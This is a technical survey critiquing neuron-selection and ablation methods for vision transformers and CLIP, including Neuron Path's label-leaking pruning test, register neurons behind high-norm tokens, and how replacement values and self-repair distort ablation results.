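Zeroing 12 random neurons would show how much damage to expect from zeroing any 12. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), which looks for groups of connected neurons that represent a concept, includes a random control. In its tests on a ViT and related models, ablating random neurons lowered average accuracy by 0.81 points. That is a larger drop than zeroing the influence pattern's neurons caused on ViT-B-16, although the two experiments probably removed different numbers of neurons. If zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, choosing the most active ones would be no better than choosing at random on the first three models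 in the table.

Activation times gradient takes the least compute of the rules that use the label, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. Comparing it with Neuron Path would show whether Neuron Path's 20 integration steps and layer-by-layer search are worth the extra compute.

The most important missing baseline is single-neuron integrated gradients, because the main claim for Neuron Path is that scoring neurons jointly works better than scoring them separately. If the effects of zeroing neurons in different layers added up, picking the highest-scoring neuron in each layer would produce the largest drop in the correct class's probability, and a joint search could at best match it. If Neuron Path beat this baseline, that would be evidence that interactions between neurons matter. Without this comparison, the experiment supports using the label and gradients together, but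 not scoring neurons jointly.

The influence-pattern baseline may also have done worse because its greedy search can miss the strongest path. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, propose a search that avoids this problem for a mathematically equivalent measure. For each partial path, the search computes an upper limit on how strong any completed version could be, and always extends the path with the highest limit. Once a complete path is stronger than every remaining limit, no other path can be stronger. They ran this search on simple networks of up to 12 layers with 128 neurons each, or about 10²⁸ paths. A ViT-B has far more paths, as well as attention layers, so the search might be too slow there.

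### Why a very active neuron may have little effect

Liu and colleagues point out that a very active neuron can have a small effect, either because every route from the neuron to the output is weak or because strong routes cancel each other.

They found a case of the second kind in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was very active on images of 3s but contributed little to the score for "3". The neuron connects to that score through 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths across the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions along these paths nearly cancelled, although they were about as large as those to scores the neuron strongly affected, such as "9", which it raised, and "8", which it lowered.

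A neuron like this would look unimportant in a zeroing test, and its net effect on that prediction is in fact small. But Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its activation and contribution were poorly correlated, so the example doesn't show how common cancellation is. The network is also much simpler than a vision transformer.

The BERT results suggest another possibility, that some neurons are very active on nearly every image. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the same neuron had the largest value in its layer. If one neuron per layer had the largest value on most images, the activation results for ViT-B-16 would describe about a dozen unusual neurons, tested thousands of times.

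A gradient-based score can avoid such neurons if it measures the neuron's value relative to its average. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruning in vision transformers, does this to find the 50 most important MLP neurons for each class in the last layer. It ranks them by

$\left|\dfrac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_n}\,(a_n-\bar a_n)\right|$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $\bar a_n$ is the neuron's average value. A neuron with a value of 5.0 and an average of 5.0 gets a score of zero, however large its gradient is. A neuron that rises from an average of 0.1 to 0.6 can score highly.

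The poor results for the activation rule apply only to picking the neuron with the largest raw value in each layer. They don't show that activation is uninformative, or that a longer list of active neurons would do equally badly.

### Similar classes, similar paths

Wang and colleagues also checked whether Neuron Path picks the same neurons for images of the same class. For each class, they found the paths for its 50 validation images and counted how often each neuron appeared. At most layers of ViT-B-16, a few neurons appeared much more often than the rest.

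For each class, they then divided each neuron's count by the number of selections in its layer, which gave a matrix with one entry for every neuron in every layer. They measured the similarity of two classes by the cosine similarity of their matrices.

For randomly chosen classes, they display samples from the 5% of other classes with the most similar matrices and the 5% with the least similar. Classes with similar matrices also tend to be similar in meaning. They conclude that the model uses particular neurons for particular kinds of object.

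The label could produce part of this pattern, because the method selects neurons that support the same output for all 50 images of a class. In the last layer, a neuron's gradient depends heavily on how well its output direction matches the classifier's weights for that class, which are the same for every image. Two breeds of dog probably have similar weights, so the method could pick similar neurons for both even if the model processed the photos quite differently.

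Running the method on the same images with a different target class would help separate these explanations. If photos of tabbies produced the usual tabby path only when the target was "tabby", the path would depend mostly on the target. Any part of the path that stayed the same when the target was "teapot" would reflect the image. Comparing the results with those of the activation rule would also help. That rule uses no label, so any similarity between classes in the neurons it selects would have to come from the images.

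The evidence that classes with similar meanings have similar paths consists of examples, with no overall measure of how well the two kinds of similarity match. Such a measure could use the WordNet hierarchy.

### Pruning with the true class

If Neuron Path finds the neurons that matter, a model should keep working when those neurons stay and many others go. Wang and colleagues tested this in three steps:

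1. For each class, run a version of Neuron Path that keeps several neurons per layer on 40 of the 50 validation images.
2. Count how often each neuron appears, and keep the 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 most frequent in each layer.
3. On the other ten images of that class, set 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the remaining neurons to zero.

They report that accuracy stayed robust even when a large share of the other neurons were set to zero. Keeping five neurons per layer worked best, and keeping more lowered accuracy. They conclude that most MLP neurons are redundant or even harmful and that only a small subset has a significant effect.

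The problem is in step 3, where the true class of the test image decides which neurons the model keeps. A photo of a tabby goes through a version of the model with the neurons chosen for "tabby", and a photo of a tiger goes through a different version, so the choice of version reveals the correct class. In the extreme case, each version could predict its own class for every image, and the test would report 100% accuracy even though the models ignored the photos. An ordinary classifier doesn't get this information, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the accuracy in this test.

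Running images through the version made for another class would show how serious the problem is. If the tabby version often classified tigers as "tabby", the retained neurons would be pushing the model towards one answer instead of helping it tell classes apart. The leak might also explain why keeping more neurons lowered accuracy, since the extra neurons may be less specific to the class.

The experiment also doesn't show that most neurons are redundant. Selecting five neurons in each of 12 layers gives 60 per class. Across 1,000 classes, that makes 60,000 selections from only 36,864 neurons, so in principle every neuron could be selected for at least one class.

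Wang and colleagues compare their pruned model with ViT-Slim, a compression method that learns which parts of a transformer to remove. Their model scored 67.7% and ViT-Slim scored 9.96%, but ViT-Slim normally produces one smaller model for all classes and can't use the answer to choose a version. They also acknowledge that the small amount of training data held ViT-Slim back.

The comparison with selection by activation is more useful. This table gives the model's accuracy with all but five neurons per layer set to zero. "Depth" is the number of layers in the path.

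| Depth | Most active neurons | Neuron Path |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| 9 | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 53.2% | 54.1% |

The methods are nearly tied. At depth 12, they differ by 0.9 points, or about 87 of the 10,000 test images. It isn't clear whether Wang and colleagues also chose the most active neurons class by class. If they did, Neuron Path lost most of its lead when both methods could use the label, which suggests that the label mattered a lot in the first experiment. If they chose neurons for each test image instead, the activation rule almost matched Neuron Path even though it didn't use the label.

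The first experiment also removes only one neuron per layer, while the second removes all but five, so a neuron could matter in one and not in the other. Because the attention layers stay intact, some of the 54.1% may not depend on which neurons are kept. Keeping five random neurons per layer would show how much depends on the choice.

### Evidence from language models and CLIP

Later papers cite Neuron Path, but apparently none replicates its comparison or applies its method to CLIP. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), for example, mentions it as earlier work on vision transformers but studies the connections between components instead of sets of neurons. The best additional evidence comes from other kinds of network and other components.

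In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of ranking the rows of weight matrices in language models. Each row produces one number in the output of an attention or MLP layer, so "row" is a broader category than "neuron" as used for vision transformers here. They scored the rows on 128 pieces of training text, set some rows to zero and measured the model's perplexity on separate test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Because the test text is separate, the rankings can't benefit from its correct answers, which avoids the main weakness of the Neuron Path test.

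These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of all rows set to zero. A good ranking should give low perplexity in the first column and high perplexity in the second.

| Ranking | Lowest-ranked rows zeroed | Highest-ranked rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 1,540,000 |

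Removing the rows that activation ranked lowest ruined the model, leaving it with a perplexity of 139,874, about what uniform guessing over its vocabulary would give. Integrated gradients were far better at finding rows the model could do without. The second column is less informative because removing the top 30% of rows ruined the model under every ranking, including activation.

Much of the difference in the first column comes from choosing the right layers. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as a given method had. Perplexity was 1,301 with the layer counts from integrated gradients, far below the result for activation, and 459 with the counts from LRP, which is better than LRP's own choice of rows. Integrated gradients clearly improved on their control, so they also helped to choose rows within layers. In the Neuron Path experiment, every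 method picks one neuron per layer, so choosing better layers can't explain Neuron Path's lead.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with the class-level patterns in ViT-B-16. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows using 8 pieces of text and then 128, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994 for activation and 0.913 for LRP. A high correlation shows that a method picks almost the same components each time, but not that it picks the right ones.

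For vision-language models, *From Heads to Neurons* compared its intervention-based ranking with activation-based ones by masking the top 1% of neurons from each on four tasks. Masking the neurons from its ranking reduced performance more. Masking those chosen by one baseline, which uses entropy, even improved performance on answering questions about images and on reading text in them. The paper compared its method with a gradient-based one only on speed, so that comparison doesn't show which of the two finds more important neurons.

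The closest test on CLIP comes from Dreyer and colleagues. They used the sparse-autoencoder components of the final class token in a ViT-L/14 and took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each image, they set the ten components each method ranked highest to zero one by one and measured the image's similarity to its class name, where lower is better. The similarity, averaged over these steps and multiplied by 100, was 17 to 18 for integrated gradients, between 19 and 22 for activation alone, and 25 to 26 for a random order of the active components. Activation alone therefore achieved roughly half or more of integrated gradients' improvement over random order. Activation times gradient did as well as integrated gradients or slightly better, with about a tenth of the computation.

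Choosing by activation did worst at the first step, where the most active component in ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14 sometimes contributed nothing to the similarity or even lowered it. The Neuron Path experiment tests only the most active neuron in each layer, so it may have tested this method where it is weakest.

Dreyer and colleagues also tried a ranking that uses the class name but no gradients. It multiplies each component's activation by the similarity between the component's direction and the class name. This ranking worked about as well as the gradient-based ones when components were removed, but it often did worse in the reverse test, which starts with all components at zero and restores them one at a time. The class name therefore seems to account for much of the gradient-based rankings' advantage over ranking by activation, at least for removal.

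Gradients can add less here than they would for most MLP neurons, because these components sit after the last transformer layer and only normalisation and a linear map separate them from the output. A neuron in layer 5 can affect the output through many later attention and MLP layers, and multiplying its activation by a single fixed direction may miss most of that effect. Selecting by activation may also work better for these components because their directions all have the same length, unlike the output weights of MLP neurons, so a larger activation always means a larger addition to the class token.

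## Selecting neurons by activation at chosen places or against other images

Wang and colleagues zeroed the neuron with the largest activation in each layer, and accuracy barely changed in three of their four models. Two other activation-based methods have found neurons whose removal clearly changes the model's output. One averages each neuron's activation over a few particular tokens. The other compares a neuron's activation on one image with its activation on other images.

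### Tokens with unusually large norms

The first method grew out of the observation that, in many vision transformers, the class token attends strongly to a few patches of plain background, such as sky or a wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, linked these patches to tokens whose norm (vector length) is roughly ten times that of the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, about 2% of tokens had such norms.

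These high-norm tokens usually occur at patches that look like their neighbours, and they hold less information about their own part of the picture. A linear classifier identified the position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a high-norm token. But high-norm tokens hold more information about the image as a whole. A linear classifier given one patch token per image classified photos of aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one, compared with 87.3% using the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patches to store and process global information.

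They solved this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The high norms moved to the registers. With DINOv2, this raised the success rate of LOST, a method for locating objects without labels, from 35.3% to 55.4% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. With OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

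### Finding the neurons behind the high norms

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that produce the high norms in existing models, mainly OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. They tracked the largest patch norm through the network on 1,000 ImageNet images. It jumped after the MLP in layer 6 (counting from 0), and the class token began to attend to the high-norm patches right afterwards.

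They then compared the activations of layer 6 neurons at the patch with the highest norm and at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the high-norm patch. In the examples shown, these neurons were active at all the high-norm tokens in the image and almost nowhere else.

Earlier layers contain similar neurons, so Jiang and colleagues automated the search:

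1. Run $M$ images through the network. In each image $I_i$, mark the set $O_i$ of tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. Score every neuron $n$, up to a chosen layer, by its average activation at the marked tokens:

$\mathrm{score}(n)=\dfrac{1}{M}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{M}\dfrac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{n,p}(I_i)$

3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and call them register neurons.

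For OpenCLIP, they set the threshold at 75, searched layers 0 to 5, and kept ten of 18,432 neurons. For DINOv2's ViT-L/14, they set it at 150 and kept 45 neurons from layers 0 to 17. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* that these settings depend on the architecture and that someone has to choose the layers by hand. Their own method chooses the layers with an automatic score, but still ranks neurons by their activation at high-norm tokens.

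The score also doesn't subtract a neuron's activation at ordinary tokens. A neuron that is very active everywhere could rank highly even if it is unrelated to the high norms, so the ranking alone doesn't show what the neurons do.

### Moving the high norms to another token

Jiang and colleagues tested the register neurons by changing where in the image these neurons are active. For each neuron, they found its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied that value to a token of their choice, and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The chosen token then acquired a high norm and drew the class token's attention, while the other patches kept ordinary norms. The same procedure worked in DINOv2. They could also arrange the high norms in the shape of a heart.

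They ran two controls in OpenCLIP with random neurons, matching the number of register neurons in each layer. Copying the random neurons' own highest activations to a token did not give it a high norm, and neither did setting the random neurons to the register neurons' activations. The second control is more informative because it shows that large activations aren't enough and that the neurons' output weights also matter.

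This may be because the four register neurons that Jiang and colleagues examined in layer 5 all have large output weights in the same few entries of the token vector, so their contributions can add up. If ten neurons each add a vector of length 8, the total has length 80 when the vectors point in the same direction, but only about 25 when they are perpendicular to one another.

A harder control would use the neurons most active at ordinary patches. If those neurons couldn't move the high norms either, we would know that measuring activation at the high-norm tokens mattered.

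### Zeroing the neurons or moving their activity

The next table shows OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after several changes to the register neurons.

| Change to ViT-B/16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Register neurons zeroed | 55.6% |
| Activity moved to an added token | 71.3% |
| Register neurons zeroed, constant added to attention | 71.3% |

Zeroing ten neurons lowers accuracy by 15.7 percentage points, or about 22% of its original value. Moving their activity from the image to an added token does not lower accuracy. Jiang and colleagues call this token a test-time register. It starts as a vector of zeros and needs no training.

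For the last row, Jiang and colleagues averaged the test-time register's key and value vectors over 1,000 images and gave each attention head these averages as one extra item to attend to. A token's key determines how much attention the token gets, and its value determines what it passes on. Accuracy fully recovered, even though no token had a high norm any more. The model evidently needs something that takes up attention and makes roughly the same contribution for every image.

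Attention weights add up to one, which may be why losing this item does so much damage. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a high-norm token. If that token stops attracting attention and nothing else changes, the weights on all the other tokens become five times as large, and the head adds far more of their content than later layers normally receive.

Given this, a test-time register contains a surprising amount of information about the image. In DINOv2, a linear classifier given only this token gets 84.5% of ImageNet images right, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for a patch in the middle of the image. But at least one model, OpenCLIP, can classify images just as well when a constant replaces the token, so being able to read information from a token doesn't show that the model uses it.

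### Heatmaps, object discovery and written labels

Removing high norms from the image tokens can make heatmaps cleaner. Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's last-layer attention into object masks for ImageNet-Segmentation, which Gandelsman and colleagues used to test their neuron maps. Jiang's group also ran LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007. No public OpenCLIP model with trained registers was available for comparison.

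| Test | Model | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks (mIoU) | DINOv2 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Masks (mIoU) | OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 40.0 | n/a |
| Objects located (%) | DINOv2 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Objects located (%) | OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 30.9 | n/a |

Each model improves a lot on one test and hardly at all on the other. The gain in OpenCLIP's masks came with a drop in pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. OpenCLIP may have had little to gain in object discovery, since Darcet and colleagues found that its value vectors already filter out the high-norm tokens.

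Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, tested the method independently, with mixed results. On ImageNet-Segmentation, test-time registers raised the mIoU of DINOv2's ViT-L from 55.2 to 64.6. In the larger ViT-g, they raised it only from 47.4 to 50.5, while trained registers reached 61.4. (Their ViT-L score without registers is 17 points above the one in the table, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.) When they labelled regions by matching OpenCLIP's patch features with class names, test-time registers raised mIoU from 33.4 to 35.1 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and made almost no difference on five other datasets.

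Jiang and colleagues also used the method to hide text from CLIP, which Goh's team had fooled by adding text to a picture. They took about 1,000 photos with misleading words on them, located the text with text-recognition software, and moved the high norms onto those patches. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when the text was painted over with its average colour (7.6%). This fits the earlier finding that high-norm tokens lose their local content. A test that moved the high norms to patches without text would show how much of the improvement depends on covering the words.

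### Do other models work the same way?

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) checked the original claims about high-norm tokens on a wider range of models. They found high norms in some small models, including OpenCLIP's ViT-B, but not in DINO or in the small and base versions of DINOv2. They did not test register neurons.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also report that in DINOv2's ViT-L, some patches get a lot of attention without having a high norm. This may not conflict with Jiang and colleagues' evidence for register neurons in that model, because the two studies measured norms at different layers. Baxevanakis and colleagues used the output of the last layer, while Jiang and colleagues used the layer before it because they had noticed that the largest norms drop sharply at the end. A search that used only last-layer norms could therefore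 miss the tokens where register neurons are active.

The pattern changes more in transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. In PVT, a classifier predicted a high-norm token's position perfectly but recognised the image less accurately from it than from an ordinary token. In Swin, high-norm tokens held more detail about their own pixels than ordinary tokens did. The neurons that produce these tokens may therefore not act like the ones in OpenCLIP.

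CLIP's ResNet models have no high-norm tokens, so there was no obvious place to measure activation. The class token in these models attends very strongly to the last token, whatever the image. Bu and Gandelsman therefore zeroed each neuron in turn and ranked the neurons by how much this attention changed, which gave them fewer than 18 register neurons.

Ma and colleagues found that in DINOv2's ViT-L, the patches that later get high norms first attend unusually strongly to the class token, around layers 13 to 15. Their norms rise sharply only around layer 17. Preventing all patches from attending to the class token cut the average norm of these patches by 76%. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the same change cut it by only 18%, so copying information from the class token can't be the main cause there. Recording the register neurons' activations during this experiment would show whether they depend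 on the copied information.

Moving the high norms may also leave a deeper problem unsolved. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the main object's box. In OpenCLIP, it did for 39.8% of images without registers and 37.6% with trained registers, even though the registers had removed the high norms. Shi and colleagues argue that high norms are only a symptom of the network's tendency to store information about the object in background patches.

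### A function but no visual concept

Jiang and colleagues say that register neurons have an "image-independent role", which nobody could discover by correlating their activations with image features. They are right about the role, since moving the neurons' activity to a token outside the image leaves accuracy unchanged. But their claim about the activations is too strong, because high-norm tokens tend to appear on plain background. A method that looks at the most active regions might well label a register neuron "sky" or "blank wall". That label could even predict fairly well where the neuron is active, but it would not describe the neuron's effect on attention.

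Register neurons also differ from the units that Hesse and colleagues describe, which are active because a concept is absent. Those units still carry information about the concept, whereas a register neuron seems to affect classification in the same way for any image.

Attempts to find out what the high-norm tokens contain have been less convincing. Hong and colleagues associate the features of test-time registers with smooth, scene-level properties such as lighting and coarse layout, but the correlation with the images' smoothness was only moderate. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) associates high-norm tokens with texture and background. However, the study used the small DINOv2 model and counted the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no unusual norms in that model,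 so these may have been ordinary tokens.

### Comparing a neuron with itself on other images

For a given image, *Granular Concept Circuits* starts by selecting neurons whose activation on that image is in the top 1% of their own activations across the dataset. This excludes neurons that are just as active on most other images.

From each starting neuron, the method builds a circuit of connected neurons for one concept in the image. To find the connections, it sets the neuron to zero and measures how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. It counts increases as zero and divides each fall by the total to get that neuron's share. If the activations of three neurons fall by 0.8, fall by 0.1 and rise by 0.3, their shares are 0.89, 0.11 and 0. The method therefore ignores any neuron that the first one suppresses.

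A large share might still connect neurons that respond to unrelated things, so the method also compares their top images:

$S_{\mathrm{SF}}=\dfrac{|\,\text{top images of source}\,\cap\,\text{top images of target}\,|}{|\,\text{top images of source}\,|}$

The method keeps a connection only if the share is exceptionally large and the overlap is above the average for that layer. It then repeats the search from the newly added neurons until it finds no more connections. For a photo of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

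The main test zeroes all the neurons in an image's circuits. The controls zero the same number of neurons, chosen either at random from the whole network or only from outside the circuits (the "complement"). The table gives the average logit, the model's raw class score, over 100 ImageNet images.

| Network | Intact | Circuits zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Complement neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
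| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Zeroing the circuits does much more damage in every network. The paper takes the small effect of zeroing neurons outside the circuits as evidence that the circuits are complete. But the test zeroes only as many of these neurons as the circuits contain and leaves most of them intact, so it is effectively a second random control. Testing whether the circuits are enough on their own would require zeroing all the other neurons.

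These four networks are convolutional. The transformer tests have no complement control, and they measure accuracy because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits.

| Model | Intact | Circuits zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.6% | 58.5% | 77.2% |
| Swin-T | 81.9% | 36.9% | 81.3% |
| CLIP's ViT | 62.2% | 23.8% | 59.8% |

The method chooses these neurons without labels or gradients, so its results can't come from using the correct answer, as Neuron Path's can. The large drops are therefore good evidence that unusual activation helps to find important neurons.

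We don't know how much of the effect comes from the starting neurons and how much from the connections. The circuits may also be far larger than the sets of 12 neurons in Wang and colleagues' test, because an average image falls in the top 1% for 1% of neurons, which would be about 370 in a ViT-B. Random neurons are a weak control because many have values near zero, so zeroing them changes little. Zeroing the same number of neurons with the largest raw activations would show whether it helps to compare each neuron's activation with its own activations on other images.

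The paper also compares its connections with those of a gradient-based method by Rajaram and colleagues, which scores connections by multiplying activations by gradients and builds one circuit from a few example images. The test removes or restores connections in order of importance and plots the model's performance. A better ranking gives a steeper curve, and the gradient-based method's curves were slightly steeper. The zeroing method caused the larger total drop in performance, which the paper attributes to that method's use of separate circuits for different concepts. The comparison covers only the last block of a ResNet-50, so we can't infer from it which method would do better in the early layers of a transformer.

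Separate circuits can help explain mistakes. In one case, a ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit whose top images resembled soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did doubling the activity of a circuit for schipperke features. A single circuit for the whole prediction might have mixed the soccer-ball and schipperke features.

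### Which neurons each rule finds

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the model splits a photo of a zebra into 196 patches, four of which are background patches with high norms. Neuron A has a value of 5 at every patch of every image. Neuron B has a value of 8 at the high-norm patches and 0 elsewhere, in this photo and nearly every other image. Neuron C has a value of 1.5 at the 60 striped patches and 0 elsewhere in the photo, and is inactive on most other images.

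| Rule | Neuron chosen |
|---|---|
| Largest value at any patch | B |
| Largest average over all patches | A |
| Largest average at high-norm patches | B |
| Highest rank compared with other images | C |

To understand why the model answered "zebra", C is probably the neuron to look at, but neither rule based on raw activation over the whole image selects it. The top-1% rule selects C but would usually leave out B, because B is just as active on other photos. A circuit for this image could therefore omit a neuron that nearly every prediction depends on.

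The first row also suggests that the largest-activation baseline may sometimes have picked register neurons. Wang and colleagues zeroed only one neuron per layer, so other register neurons might have kept the norms high. Zeroing the ten register neurons one at a time in OpenCLIP would show whether a single one matters much.

Both of the better rules need a suitable comparison. To average over high-norm tokens, researchers first had to notice those tokens and suspect that they had a common cause. The top-1% rule depends on the dataset. A neuron that responds to birds will stand out on a photo of a sparrow if the other images are from ImageNet, but not if they all come from CUB-200-2011, which contains only birds.

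## What removing or changing a neuron can show

Zeroing the most active neuron in every layer barely changed ViT-B-16's accuracy, while zeroing ten register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's by more than 15 points. These results alone don't establish how much either group of neurons contributes. Every intervention compares a run with the neuron's own value to a run with a value the researcher chose, and a different choice can give a different result. Later layers can also respond to the change in ways that hide or exaggerate its effect, and the researcher's measure of the output may miss the effect.

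### One neuron, four verdicts

Take a made-up neuron with a value of 3 on images with stripes and 1 on all others. Half the dataset has stripes, so the neuron's mean is 2. On a photo of a tiger, the model answers "tiger" as long as the margin, the score for "tiger" minus the score for "tabby cat", is positive. If $v$ is the neuron's value and the rest of the photo stays the same, let the margin be

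$M(v) = v - 0.5 - 2\max(0,\; v-2.5)$

The neuron raises the margin by 1 per unit, but a later neuron that becomes active above 2.5 lowers it by 2 per unit.

| Replacement | Value | Margin | Change | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | | |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | "Tiger" depends on this neuron |
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | The neuron is irrelevant |
| Value from a photo without stripes | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | It supports "tiger" but doesn't decide the answer |
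| Doubled | 6 | −1.5 | −3 | It works against "tiger" |

All four measurements are correct. People usually want to know how much the neuron's response to stripes here matters, and the swap with another photo comes closest to measuring that.

Gradients can give a fifth result. Cirillo and colleagues describe attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap by multiplying the gradient by the change in value. At $v=3$ the gradient is −1 and the change is −2, so the estimate is a rise of 2 in the margin, but the swap actually lowers the margin by 1.

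Of the four replacement values, only the value 1, used in the swap, occurs naturally. Zero is below the neuron's range, 6 is above it, and no image produces the mean, which falls between two clusters of values. Even the swap may put the layer in a state that no photo produces, because its other neurons still respond to stripes.

The choice of replacement value matters less for many MLP neurons, because GELU keeps them close to zero on most images, so zero, the mean and a typical swapped value are nearly the same. The exceptions are neurons that are active all the time, which a ranking by raw activation tends to select. In the Neuron Path experiment, zeroing such neurons barely affected accuracy in three of the four models. This result is more convincing because zeroing should, if anything, exaggerate their importance.

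Natural images show the margin only at 1 and 3, and countless curves pass through those two points, so more natural images would not determine the margin at unnatural values. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this for a broad class of response functions. If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed inputs never vary, no statistic of the observed activations and outputs determines its effect. Finding the effect requires computing gradients or running the intervention.

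### Zeroing the registers of DINO models

In a real vision transformer, the choice of replacement value can change classification accuracy by more than 36 percentage points. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models trained with four register tokens. They overwrote all four registers after every layer and measured how well a linear classifier recognised ImageNet images from the class token.

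| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their average over 5,000 images | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

DINOv3 works just as well with registers from a different image, so the drop in performance from zeroing them isn't evidence that they store a lot of information about each image. Replacement tests can reveal image-specific information, since replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

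Parodi and colleagues also zeroed four random patch tokens, which lowered performance by at most one point in these small models. Zeroing the registers has a much larger effect, so this control alone would have supported the wrong conclusion. The result fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a constant can replace the activity of OpenCLIP's register neurons.

These experiments replaced whole tokens, each a vector of 384 numbers, so they don't show how much zeroing distorts results for single neurons. In DINOv3, swapping registers between images also left the patch vectors almost unchanged, perhaps because its registers hardly differ from image to image.

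### When later layers make up for the loss

Researchers first described self-repair in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its support for the model's original answer, and late MLP layers, which normally suppress that answer, suppressed it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these two changes restored about 70% of the lost support.

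In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied a lot from word to word, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

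Part of the effect requires no response from any later neuron or head. The final normalisation divides the token vector by a number $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\dfrac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score} + \dfrac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$

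If the score is 10 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score falls by only about 0.2 when $S/S' = 1.03$ and rises slightly when $S/S' = 1.06$. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair as a whole was too irregular to have a single explanation.

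### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. In their view, the components that appear to compensate were opposing the signal before anyone removed it.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on one statement and $a'$ its value on the partner statement, with midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta=a'-a$. Setting the neuron to $v$ is then a dose of

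$\lambda(v)=\dfrac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$

The dose is +1 at the neuron's own value, −1 at its value on the partner image, and 0 at the midpoint. For the stripes neuron, with an unstriped photo as the partner, the formula reduces to $\lambda = v-2$, so zeroing is a dose of −2 and doubling is +4. For a neuron with a value of 2.1 on one image and 2.0 on the other, zeroing is a dose of −41, which makes it a very different experiment from zeroing the stripes neuron.

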